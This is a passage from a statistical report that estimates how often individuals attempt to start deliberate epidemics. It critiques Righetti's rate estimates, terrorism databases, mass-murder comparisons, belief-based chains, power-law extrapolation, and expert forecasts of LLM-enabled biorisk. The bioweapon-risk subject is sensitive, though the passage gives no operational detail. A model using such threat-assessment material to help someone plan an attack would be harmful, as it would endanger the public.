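A "success" in these figures probably means that somebody attacked or tried to attack, however weak the weapon was. One of Binder's tables has a "success %" column that gives the share of events that became attacks. Anti-abortion extremists score 100 percent because all 22 of their events were attacks. Righetti's 26 successes in 130 biological attempts are also very close to Binder's 28 attacks in about 132 events. The 20 percent is therefore not the chance that a plot produces a weapon capable of mass killing. Righetti adds that it is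 likely to be too high even as a measure of acquisition, because successes are easier to observe than failures.

When discussing how often people *want* to start an epidemic, Righetti cites the same database for 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, far fewer than the earlier figure of 130. According to an appendix, he started with the 48 biological cases involving individuals and removed the 35 labelled as toxins. The main text doesn't mention that the remaining 13 cases include only individuals and exclude toxins.

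Both restrictions make sense for his purpose. The fact that someone tries to make ricin from castor beans is little evidence about whether they would release a contagious virus, and most people who try achieve nothing. Bergen (2026), writing for the CTC, a terrorism research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes ricin plots by militants in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, none of whom got as far as using the poison.

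### Ability and intent rarely coincided

Even 13 is far more than the number of people who wanted to kill on a huge scale and had some prospect of doing it. The people behind the three best-known cases of the past half-century lacked either the intent or the ability.

In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, making 751 people ill but killing no one. They could produce and spread a pathogen but did not want to kill anyone. According to Carus, they wanted to keep local people from voting in an election, and they rejected a more dangerous typhoid bacterium because a typhoid outbreak would attract too much attention.

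Anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government biodefence researcher, had sent them all. Ivins was far more skilled than almost any terrorist. According to Righetti, his suspected motive was to win political support for continuing an anthrax vaccine programme, a goal that did not require killing many people.

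Aum Shinrikyo did want mass death. It recruited scientists, had hundreds of millions of dollars, and tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but Carus found no evidence that it had managed to produce either. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and killed 13 people by Bergen's count. Aum belongs on a list of serious attempts at mass killing with a biological weapon, but it is a doubtful entry if the list is limited to capable actors, and that shorter list may be empty.

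### What two cases in 30 years can tell us

Righetti chose relevant cases using work by Rose Hadshar, who had compiled a database of organisations that pursued CBRN weapons. For each organisation, she asked whether it would have sought a pandemic agent if biology had made that feasible. Between 1970 and 2024 she found one strong case, Aum, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and R.I.S.E., a tiny American group that planned to kill most of humanity and start again. She put the expected number of cases at about 2.5. Righetti reasoned that some cases must have gone unrecorded, but also that engineering a virus is a very specific aim. He assumed these two effects offset each other and settled on two events in 30 years.

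Two events in 30 years is a rate of 2/30, or 0.07 a year. Chance alone makes this estimate very imprecise. If the true rate were 0.012 a year, the expected number of events in 30 years would be 0.36, with a 5 percent chance of two or more. If it were 0.21 a year, the expected number would be 6.3, with a 5 percent chance of two or fewer. The 90 percent interval therefore runs from 0.012 to 0.21 a year, or from one attempt every 84 years to one every five.

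A stricter analyst might decide that neither case qualifies. Adding half an event to the count, as the Idaho engineers do when a record is empty, would then give an average estimate of 0.017 attempts a year. But a rate of 0.1 a year would produce an empty 30-year record 5 percent of the time, so removing both cases only halves the upper limit, to one attempt every decade.

The interval assumes a count of two, which is open to argument. If only Hadshar's strong case counts, there was one in 55 years, or 0.018 a year. If all seven count, the rate is 0.13 a year. Righetti's model also covers only groups of up to five people, and he names Aum, the one strong case on Hadshar's list, as an example of a group too large to qualify. One could defend including Aum as a sign of how often anyone forms such an intention, but the rate would then describe people and organisations of every size, while the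 model applies it to individuals.

### Which population gives 200 million person-years?

To get a per-person rate for a model, Righetti converted two events in 30 years into "~2 per 200M" person-years, or 0.01 attempts per million person-years. He assigned this rate to people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

If 200 million person-years accumulated over 30 years, the population must have been about 6.7 million people. No group in his model is that size:

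| Group in the model | People | Person-years in 30 years | Attempts per million person-years, if the group made two |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 4.5 million | 0.44 |
| People with a STEM bachelor's degree | 20 million | 600 million | 0.0033 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 6 billion | 0.00033 |

The 200 million matches the number of *people* in the last group, so someone may have confused people with person-years, but Righetti gives no derivation to check this against. Two events in 30 years among 20 million STEM graduates should give a rate of 0.0033 per million, a third of the stated 0.01. At the stated rate, those graduates would make 0.2 attempts a year, or six in 30 years instead of two.

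The appendix reaches 0.01 by another route, and there the arithmetic works. It takes the 13 individuals who pursued agents other than toxins, assumes that half were STEM graduates, and divides by 21 million graduates over 30 years:

(13 × 0.5) / (21 million × 30) = 6.5 / 630 million = 0.01 per million person-years

The figure is based on 6.5 cases of individuals who pursued some pathogen, whether or not they wanted to cause an epidemic. Righetti concedes that far fewer people would be willing to use a pandemic agent, but argues that unrecorded attempts mostly offset this. The 0.5 is also uncertain, because education was unknown for about half of the people. The only information given about the rest is that at least half had an undergraduate education or higher, not necessarily in science. Hadshar's 2.5 cases give about one attempt per 450 million person-years, or 0.002 per million.

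The numerator and denominator may also cover different populations. The Maryland events come from 65 countries, but elsewhere in the appendix Righetti treats the 20 million graduates as part of an American population of 210 million aged 15 to 64. If the graduates are American here too, the calculation divides plots worldwide by the number of American graduates. Americans account for 21 percent of all events in the database. If they also account for 21 percent of the 6.5, the rate drops from 0.01 to 0.002 per million, the same as Hadshar's. Together, these corrections put the rate anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.01 per million. Righetti's final rates for each group also draw on other kinds of evidence.

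### Plots that nobody recorded

All of these corrections pull the rate down. The missing cases pull it up, and they could easily matter more.

Some plots are missing from these counts because of the databases' inclusion rules. The Global Terrorism Database may omit plots that police foiled or plotters abandoned. The Maryland database is meant to include both, but Binder could identify only 32 abandoned plots in 35 years. In 12 of those, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. A British couple, for example, planned to use ricin in 2016 and then turned to a bomb. Binder suspects that other conventional attackers may also have considered a chemical or biological weapon first and dropped the idea before anyone knew. Those cases would matter for a count of attempts only if the person had started work on the weapon.

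Other plots never become public. Nuclear plants must report every unplanned reactor trip, but Righetti quotes a 2022 US government assessment that found no requirement to report apparently ideological crimes that state and local authorities had dealt with themselves. Police may also decide to keep a case quiet. Records from other countries are even less complete. The Maryland database has 24 events in China, and 22 of them are the acts of a single group that the Chinese government chose to report in 1998.

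The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population but 21 percent of the recorded events. If the rest of the world had as many events per person and reported them as fully, the list would have about 3,000 events instead of 593. Binder, discussing a similar excess of Americans among the individuals in START's files, thinks open courts and press coverage are a more likely explanation than Americans being more prone to such plots.

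Even large conspiracies have stayed hidden. After the Rajneeshee poisonings, a public health investigation failed to find the cause, and an Oregon official blamed unsanitary restaurant workers. Investigators learned the truth a year later, when the commune was collapsing and former members began to talk. Japanese police discovered Aum's biological programme only after the subway attack. Carus also describes an alleged attempt by the Japanese military to infect members of a League of Nations commission in 1932, which became public in 1994. A person who works alone, fails and gives up has no accomplices who could inform on them and no victims whose injuries could prompt an investigation.

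The only rough indication of how far public records might undercount comes from ricin. Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that the true "intention rate" was above 10 a year, more than 30 times as high. If serious attempts to start an epidemic were under-recorded to the same degree, the two recorded in 30 years would imply a true total of 60, or two a year.

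There are good reasons not to apply that multiplier. The specialists were estimating intentions, while the 0.3 is a count of incidents, so part of the gap comes from comparing different stages. Another part comes from which sources people check. START has begun a separate database of purely criminal CBRN events, with 71 entries so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023. By Binder's percentages, about 20 involve ricin. If 62 percent of those are American, as for the criminal events overall, there was more than one American ricin case a year, about four times the rate Righetti took from public listings. These cases had not been hidden. For instance, four of the five toxin attacks aimed at US presidents since 2012 are missing from the main database only because the motive was criminal.

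The estimates still range from roughly one a year to more than ten, and only the specialists' impressions support the higher number. The specialists may well have seen files that outsiders cannot. But building a virus is much harder than buying castor beans, so the share of ricin plots that escape notice is weak evidence of the share of virus projects that do.

### Could the overlap between lists reveal the missing cases?

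Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the lake's fish they caught the first time. Researchers also use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate numbers of people, with two lists in place of two catches.

Suppose a country has had an unknown number of plots. A team working from court records finds 40, and a team working from newspapers finds 30, of which 12 are also on the first list. The newspapers therefore picked up 12 of the 40 court cases, or 30 percent. If they picked up 30 percent of all plots, their 30 cases imply a total of 100:

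total = cases on first list × cases on second list / cases on both

total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two teams have found 58 different plots between them, so 42 are missing from both lists. The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a plot's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other.

Now suppose that there are 100 plots, but only 50 led to an arrest or an attack, and nobody noticed the other 50. Both teams can find only the first kind. The court team finds 40 of those 50 and the newspaper team finds 30, and by chance alone 24 will be on both lists. The formula then gives 40 × 30 / 24, which is 50. This estimate covers only the plots that came to light, and the analyst could not tell from the two lists that any others were missing.

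The real lists are less independent than that. Newspapers learn about plots from the police and the courts. Carus took about half of all his cases from earlier compilations, including an extract from a RAND database and a working list from the Monterey Institute. START maintains both of the other databases described here. Copying increases the overlap and so lowers the estimated total. Different rules for inclusion have the opposite effect. START's criminal database is meant for events that its ideological database leaves out, so comparing the two would produce almost no overlap and a far too large total.

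Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information have a better chance of narrowing the uncertainty. A classified list would add cases, but an arrest puts a plot in both police files and newspapers, so the classified and public lists would still overlap too much for capture-recapture to work. The method would need at least one list from a source that can detect a plot even when nobody has been arrested, informed on or hurt.

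## Inference from more common violence and from extreme beliefs

Only two or three attempts have been recorded in several decades, so counting them directly leaves their frequency uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Analysts therefore also estimate it from things that are common enough to count. Some start from other kinds of murder and judge how much rarer an attempt to start an epidemic must be. Others start from the number of people who believe the world should be destroyed, or from the death tolls of ordinary terrorist attacks.

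These estimates all need a *reference class*, the set of past events the analyst treats as comparable to the one being estimated. A virologist who tried to start an epidemic would be a murderer, a terrorist, a scientist and perhaps somebody who had just lost a job. Each of these groups has its own rate of violence, and the data don't determine which rate to use, so the estimate depends on which events the analyst judges similar. This is called the *reference-class problem*. Engineers also face it when they pool records from different pipes, but they can examine the steel to check how similar the pipes are.

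### Other kinds of murder

Righetti wanted to estimate what he calls the *radicalization rate*, the share of people in a group who would start work on an epidemic weapon in a given year. He counts someone only after at least a month of serious, sustained effort. Of those who last one month, he expects about a third to last three months and 8 percent to last a year.

His comparisons look like this when converted to a common unit:

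| Comparison | Events | Rate per million person-years | Righetti's view of epidemic terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 6 attempts, 1970–2024 | 0.3 | More than 10 times rarer |
| American serial killers, 1980s | 768 | 0.3 | More than 10 times rarer |
| American serial killers, early 2010s | 117 | 0.05 | More than 10 times rarer |
| American mass shootings, all kinds | 845, 1976–2018 | 0.08 | More than 10 times rarer |
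| American mass shootings in public | 158, 1976–2018 | 0.015 | More than 10 times rarer |
| Plots to kill a US president | 32 since the Second World War | 0.0025 | About as common |

The factor of ten is Righetti's judgement, not a derived figure. He gives reasons why the comparisons are imperfect. A pilot needs far less than a month to prepare, the serial-killer figures seem to include only killers the police identified, and the American rate of mass shootings is four to six times that of the rest of the world. However, he doubts that epidemic terrorism is ten times rarer than plots against presidents, because killing a sitting president is such a specific aim, and he takes the rate of those plots as close to a best guess for epidemic terrorism.

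He gives two versions of that rate. In the appendix, he divides 32 plots by an average population of 175 million American adults over the whole period and gets one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. In the main text, he gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. The appendix is right, since 175 million people over nearly 80 years make about 14 billion person-years, or a little over 400 million per plot. He evidently counted the 32 plots twice in the main text, which makes that rate more than 30 times too high.

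The other comparisons could have exposed the mistake. At 0.1 per million, attempts to start an epidemic would be slightly more common than American mass shootings of every kind, but Righetti thinks those shootings are more than ten times as common as the attempts. If he is right about the factor of ten, public mass shootings give the lowest upper limit on attempts, 0.0015 per million. That limit is a little too low, because it leaves out people who planned a shooting for a month and then gave up, while the epidemic attempts may include projects dropped after a month.

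An analyst can test the method by using one known rate to predict another. Using the rate of plots against presidents to predict how often airline pilots try to crash their own planes would give an estimate more than a hundred times too low. Opportunity probably explains much of the gap, since a pilot has the means at hand every working day, while an assassin has to get past the Secret Service. By the same reasoning, the rate for pilots could be informative about virologists, and the rate for assassins about people with no training.

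Righetti also looked for closer matches in 15 case studies of people with *omnicidal* motives (a wish to kill everyone) or similar ones, which the philosopher Émile Torres published in 2018. He thought about three came close, including Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent mail bombs to bring down industrial society, and a scientist in Aum Shinrikyo. From these he assumed that between 0.5 and 3 science graduates would pursue epidemic terrorism over 20 years if it were feasible, which is 0.001 to 0.007 per million person-years. This estimate is not independent of the counts of past plots, since Aum appears in both.

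### From beliefs to attempts

In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) asked who would cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects if they had the means, and noted how little researchers had discussed the question. According to the essay *who shapes global risk*, two works that Torres published in 2018 tried to catalogue every kind of person or group that might cause such a catastrophe. A catalogue can show that such people exist but not how many there are. Righetti tried to estimate the number.

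He took three kinds of belief from Torres. Some apocalyptic believers want to destroy the world in order to save it. Some misanthropes hate humanity, or think that ending life would reduce suffering. Some radical environmentalists would welcome a collapse of industry or of the human population. His calculation is then a chain:

attempts per year = people with such beliefs × share who endorse violence × share of those who act in a given year × share of acts aimed at an epidemic

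| Factor, for 210 million Americans aged 15 to 64 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share with such beliefs | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Share of believers who endorse violence | 2% | 8% |
| Adjustment because these beliefs are unusually extreme | × 1 | × 4 |
| Share of endorsers who act in a given year | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Share of acts aimed at an epidemic | 10% | 50% |

Multiplying all the low values gives 0.00035 attempts a year in the United States, and multiplying all the high ones gives 28. Righetti ran a simulation that combines the ranges. Its 90 percent interval is much narrower, from 0.0056 to 1.7 attempts a year, because five extreme values seldom occur together. The narrower interval is justified if the errors in the factors are unrelated. It equals about 0.00003 to 0.008 attempts a year per million people, which he rounds outwards to 0.00002 to 0.01.

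The median is 0.1 attempts a year, or 0.0005 per million person-years. The mean is higher, at 0.46 a year, because a small chance of very high values pulls it up, as in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment.

Righetti estimated how many people hold these extreme beliefs by comparing the size of their Reddit forums with the forums of mainstream movements for which there are polls. Two misanthropic forums have 5 to 12 percent as many members as the environmental one. But misanthropy gets 240 percent as many internet searches as environmentalism, so the two measures differ by a factor of at least 20. One of the two forums is about antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, which a person can hold without wishing anyone dead. The forum figures imply 1 to 4 million American misanthropes, yet Righetti's total for all three beliefs is about 450,000. He doesn't explain the reduction, though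 he warns that such groups contain many unserious members.

In the main text, Righetti cites Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, for how often people act violently on extreme beliefs. That paper measures support for violence, not how often supporters act on it. Its main finding is that surveys can overstate this support. Earlier polls offered five answers, four of which counted as support. If 31 percent of respondents pick an answer at random, such a poll will report about 25 percent support even when nobody supports violence.

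In four survey experiments, Westwood and colleagues described specific crimes and checked whether respondents had taken in what they read. Their median estimate of support was 2.9 percent, compared with 18.5 percent in earlier work. The 2024 paper *Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports a similar figure of 1.7 percent for political murder. These estimates depend on assumptions about inattentive respondents. For a story about a political murder, the 95 percent interval for support was 1.8 to 4.2 percent, but it widened to between 0.9 and 25 percent when the analysis allowed inattentive respondents to hold any view.

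Far fewer people say they are willing to kill for a political aim than say that political violence is justified. Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, surveyed 8,248 adults. They found that 35.6 percent thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims, while 1.8 percent were very or completely willing to kill somebody for such an aim. The survey's answer scales had no neutral midpoint, a design that Westwood and colleagues criticise. Wintemute and colleagues reply that offering a midpoint encourages lazy answers, and they count only answers stronger than "somewhat" or "sometimes".

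If 1.8 percent of 250 million adults say they are willing to kill, that is 4.5 million people. Westwood and colleagues cite 48 incidents of political violence in the United States in 2019, or about one for every 94,000 of those people. The survey and the incident count cover different years and use different definitions, and some of the 4.5 million were surely joking or not paying attention. Still, the comparison shows that survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do.

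Righetti used counts of crimes to estimate what share of people with extreme beliefs act on them each year. Between 2001 and 2017, at least 471 Americans joined foreign jihadist organisations, about 29 a year. He divided this by an estimated 184,800 American Muslims who thought suicide bombing could be justified, which gives one in about 6,000. At the other end of his range, 0.7 far-right killings a year among 451,500 people who endorsed political murder give one in about 650,000. This hundredfold range comes mostly from counting different acts. Joining an armed group abroad is a serious crime, but it is very different from trying to kill thousands of people. His count of far-right attacks and plots, one a year for every 22,000 supporters, is closer to a count of such attempts.

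Careless survey answers may have little effect on this estimate. If they double the apparent number of supporters, they also halve the apparent rate at which supporters act, so the product of the two stays the same. The errors cancel only if polls exaggerate the number of jihadist or far-right supporters, for whom Righetti measured the rate, by the same factor as the number of misanthropes, to whom he applied it.

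**How many would choose an epidemic?** Righetti calls his figure of 10 to 50 percent highly uncertain, and it may be the weakest number in his calculation. He cites about 3,000 terrorist attacks in the United States from the Global Terrorism Database. The same database lists 21 American attacks with biological agents, or 0.7 percent of that total. If misanthropes chose biological weapons as rarely as other terrorists, the estimate would fall more than thirtyfold. People who want humanity to end have more reason to choose a contagious agent, so the true share is presumably higher than 0.7 percent, but Righetti has no data showing that it is as high as 10 percent.

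The chain also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out everyone who wants to kill on a large scale but has no ideology. Righetti gives the example of Thomas Crooks, who tried to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 without a clear political motive. Because of this omission, he treats the belief-based result as a lower bound. Leaving these people out does lower the estimate, but the result could still be too high if the factors in the chain are too high.

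### The rates Righetti settles on

In the appendix, Righetti averages the belief-based estimate with the one from counted events and concludes that a person has a 1-in-a-billion chance of seriously pursuing epidemic terrorism in a given year. This is 0.001 per million person-years, with a 90 percent interval from 0.0002 to 0.02. The final rates in the main text are 10 to 300 times higher:

| Group | People | Rate per million person-years | 90 percent interval | Attempts per year if the rate applied to the whole group |
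|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.03–3 | 0.045 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.003–0.3 | 0.6 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.01 | 0.003–0.3 | 2 |

He gives biologists a higher rate because they are more aware that such a weapon is possible and more likely to succeed. Somebody who expects a one-in-five chance of success after three months of work is more likely to start than somebody who expects a one-in-a-hundred chance after a year. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, was a biodefence researcher. The argument is plausible, but one case is too little evidence to tell whether the rate among biologists is ten times that among other graduates, rather than three or a hundred times.

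The estimated rates are harder to defend than their ranking. Once the rate for presidential plots is corrected to 0.0025, the estimate of 0.03 for graduates is higher than every rate Righetti derives from past plots, Torres's cases or beliefs. The remaining support for it is that many attempts may go unrecorded, and that experts and forecasters gave even higher answers in a survey, which Righetti treats as an upper limit.

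The last column of the table adds up to about 2.6 attempts a year, roughly 40 times the rate of two in 30 years that Righetti derived from recorded cases. People without a science degree would make three-quarters of these attempts. Their central rate is a third of the rate for graduates, but the interval is the same for both groups. In his model, Righetti applies the rates only to the roughly 170,000 people he thinks could succeed, who would make about 0.01 attempts a year, or one in a century.

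### Why such intent could be rarer or commoner

Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible. They want attention for a cause, and a bomb or an assassination is a much easier way to get it. A contagious disease would also kill their own supporters, and al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. Terrorists can also be wary of untried methods. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity. Neither al-Qaeda nor the Islamic State seems to have become more interested in biological weapons after the COVID-19 pandemic showed what a virus can do.

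These points apply best to organisations. An individual has fewer allies to protect. Torres quotes members of online communities who say they would welcome new viruses against humans. A person who wants to shock the public may choose a weapon because nobody has used it before. Violence also comes in waves, because attackers copy one another. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and people with no links to a group carried out about half of them. A 30-year average rate would not show a similar wave of plots to cause epidemics until it was well under way.

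Some American officials and researchers believe that a wave of misanthropic violence has already begun. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the 2025 bombing in Palm Springs as part of a pattern of attacks that fit no established ideology and grow out of online subcultures that see existence as futile and cruel. Such violence is called *nihilistic violent extremism*. According to Outside the Beltway's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism?*, the term first appeared in a court case against a Wisconsin teenager who had killed his parents in February 2025 to further a plan for starting a civil war. The article first suggests that the three cases it discusses are one-offs that look related only to people searching for a trend, but then acknowledges that others besides reporters and the Justice Department see a pattern.

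There are too few cases to rule out that they are unrelated. A new label also makes a trend look steeper than it is, because officials apply it to new cases without reclassifying old ones. But the Palm Springs attack shows that at least one person with this general outlook was prepared to use a bomb. The belief-based estimate needs this kind of evidence, and a list of all such attacks over 20 years would be a better basis for it than the membership of a Reddit forum.

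### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Seismologists estimate how often very large earthquakes happen from the sizes of the many smaller ones. Clauset and Woodard (2013) did the same for terrorism in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They estimated how likely it was that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill at least 2,749 people, the number killed, by their count, in the attacks on New York on 11 September 2001.

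Their data were 13,274 deadly attacks from around the world. Most killed a few people and a handful killed hundreds. Such a distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large values are rare but much more common than a bell curve would allow. One heavy-tailed distribution is the *power law*. Fitted to the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people, it gives

share of these attacks that kill at least x people = (10 / x)^1.4

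An attack ten times as deadly is therefore about 25 times as rare. For x = 2,749 the share is 0.000385, and with 994 attacks the expected number of that size is 0.38. By the Poisson formula, the probability of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.38) = 0.32

This calculation assumes the curve is known. To allow for uncertainty about the curve, Clauset and Woodard removed the September 11 attack from the data, drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a new curve to each sample and averaged the results. The power law gave a 30 percent chance, with a 90 percent interval of 20 to 41 percent. When they also let the curve's starting point vary, they got 35 percent, with an interval of 18 to 67. Two other heavy-tailed curves fit the data about equally well and gave 19 percent (12 to 27) and 11 percent (6 to 17).

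They summarise this as 11 to 35 percent, which covers only the central estimates. The intervals together run from 6 to 67 percent, and the Global Terrorism Database, with its broader definition of terrorism, gave 53 percent. The conclusion that September 11 was not a statistical outlier holds across all these figures, but they are less useful to a planner who wants to know whether to expect such an attack every 40 years or every 600.

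The estimates become less certain the further they extend beyond the data. On the same power law, an attack that kills at least 10,000 people should happen about once in 640 years, and one that kills at least a million about once in 400,000 years. If the exponent were 1.2 instead of 1.4, attacks the size of September 11 would be three times as frequent, and attacks with a million deaths ten times as frequent. Some of the random samples gave an exponent close to 1.2. The largest attack left in the data killed about 500 people, so a million deaths is 2,000 times the largest value used to fit the curve.

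Clauset and Woodard's method also assumes that the process behind the attacks stays the same, and they doubt that this holds in the long run, partly because technology changes. A contagious weapon would be such a change. The record contains bombings of every size up to several hundred deaths, but there need not be a similar series of medium-sized contagious attacks from which to extrapolate. Most attempts would probably kill nobody, while one that succeeded might kill millions, because the toll depends on how far the disease spreads after the attack. For chemical and biological attacks alone, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 2.3 percent chance of one as deadly as September 11 over the 40 years, with an interval from 0 to 8.5 percent. That estimate reflects the weapons terrorists had used by 2007, none of which had started an epidemic.

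*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) also questions predictions of rare events that rest only on history. In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Clauset and Woodard (2014) answer that the sizes of attacks are so regular worldwide that the frequency of small ones may well give accurate estimates for large ones. They have some evidence for this. Using only attacks from before 1998, nearly all of them international, they still found a 48 percent chance of an attack as large as September 11 over the 40 years, even though nobody had yet flown airliners into skyscrapers. Attacks by a new method can therefore fit the earlier pattern of sizes, although a crashed airliner, like a bomb, kills only the people it hits.

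Statistics can help a little in estimating how often entirely new methods appear. In the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky argues that nobody can calculate the probability of a single yes-or-no event, such as a nuclear war next year. When there are many kinds of event, however, the Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind not seen before. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If 1,000 attacks included 30 methods used only once, the next attack would have about a 3 percent chance of using a new method. Orlitsky and his students used the formula to predict attacks in cities with little or no previous terrorism, and the predictions matched the record well. The formula does not estimate how many people a new method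 would kill.

Extrapolation by size also starts at a later stage than the other methods, because Clauset and Woodard's database contains only attacks that killed somebody. It leaves out people who failed, gave up or went to prison first. Their result is therefore the frequency of successful attacks under the security measures of the time, and it does not estimate the frequency of attempts.

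## Expert forecasts of attempts and attacks

Counts and comparisons describe the past, but experts can allow for AI systems that did not exist when most of the recorded plotters were active. They may also know about plots that never reached a court or a newspaper. Several researchers have therefore asked experts for numerical estimates. Most of these researchers ask how likely an attack is, so the answers combine how often people try with how often they succeed.

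A forecaster who puts the chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.3 percent a year might expect a serious attempt about every three years, each with a 1 percent chance of success. Another with the same forecast might expect one attempt a century with a 30 percent chance of success. The two agree on the current risk but should disagree sharply about how much AI could raise it. If AI made every attempt succeed, the first would expect an epidemic about every three years and the second would expect one a century. A forecast of attacks sets a minimum for the number of attempts, because every deliberate attack is also an attempt, but it sets no maximum.

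### Forecasts of an epidemic in 2028

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) was at the time the largest study of expert views on how AI might help people use biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

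The experts also said how their forecasts would change if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, reached certain skill levels. The median forecast rose to 1.5 percent if an LLM matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent when the experts also assumed that AI companies protected their models against misuse and that the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

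Most participants did not expect an LLM to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast for 2028 should therefore now be 1.5 percent. Yet the median in a later survey by the institute was again 0.3 percent, even though the question now included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes this survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, conducted after o3 had passed the test. The two panels were different, so the result does not prove that anyone changed their mind. But people may give an advance more weight when they are asked to imagine it on its own than after it has happened and is one fact among many.

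The 77 respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. Their forecasts also cover more than misuse, because Parry and colleagues count accidental releases from laboratories as human-caused.

The later survey does allow a rough estimate of how much of the risk the respondents attributed to novices. It accompanied a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6 percent completed all three, compared with 5.2 percent of those who also had LLMs, a difference that chance could easily explain. The respondents had expected 12 and 27 percent. They also said what they would think if a future trial with newer models had a different result:

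| Novices who succeed with AI in the imagined trial | Median forecast of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Five times as many competent novices should cause five times as many attacks by novices, if the same number try. The total forecast only slightly more than doubles. The answers fit a simple split, in which 0.1 percentage points of the original risk come from novices and 0.2 from everything else, such as accidents, governments and trained scientists:

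0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7

0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2

The second result is close to the 1.3 percent the respondents gave. If they also expected more novices to try as success became more likely, the novices' share of today's risk would be even smaller. This estimate is rough because the medians may come from different people and, taken together, may not match any one person's beliefs. Still, it suggests that at most about a third of the 0.3 percent reflects expected attacks by novices, the group that dominates discussions of AI misuse.

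### Asking about intent

Righetti reports a survey whose respondents did estimate the rate of attempts. Their estimates ranged from under 1 to 100 attempts a year per million people with PhDs in laboratory biology, and from under 0.01 to 100 per million science and engineering graduates. He treats these estimates as upper bounds. His own central rates, 0.3 per million for the PhD holders and 0.03 per million for the graduates, are near the low end of the ranges.

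The high answers are hard to believe when expressed as numbers of attempts. At 100 per million, the 150,000 biologists in his model would make 15 attempts a year and the 20 million graduates would make 2,000. The United States had about 20 mass shootings of all kinds a year between 1976 and 2018. Graduates would have to start work on epidemic weapons 100 times as often as that, and almost all of those attempts would have to go unnoticed.

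A respondent can easily give such an answer without believing what it implies, because few people can intuitively grasp the difference between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million. Both can seem like a cautious way of saying "hardly anyone". Respondents may also have counted different things as attempts. Someone who counts a week of reading and a few purchases will give a much higher number than someone who requires Righetti's month of sustained work.

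The survey is better evidence that experts disagree widely about the rate than that the rate is high. A specialist who has worked with the police might have good reason to name a rate well above anything in a database. But even taken at face value, the answers don't produce an estimate. The range for graduates covers a factor of more than 10,000, and because its lower end is only "under 0.01", it is compatible with every rate Righetti derived from past plots and extreme beliefs.

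Righetti also asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review his estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic was 0.1 percent, close to his 0.15 percent. They could see his model and numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent forecasts would be.

### The Lugar survey, twenty years later

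Older forecasts have the advantage that their deadlines have passed. In late 2004 and early 2005, the American senator Richard Lugar sent questions about nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks to 132 specialists in national security, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published these results:

| Event | Within 5 years: average (median) | Within 10 years: average (median) |
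|---|---|---|
| Attack involving a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) |
| Terrorist "dirty bomb" that affects a major portion of a city | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) |

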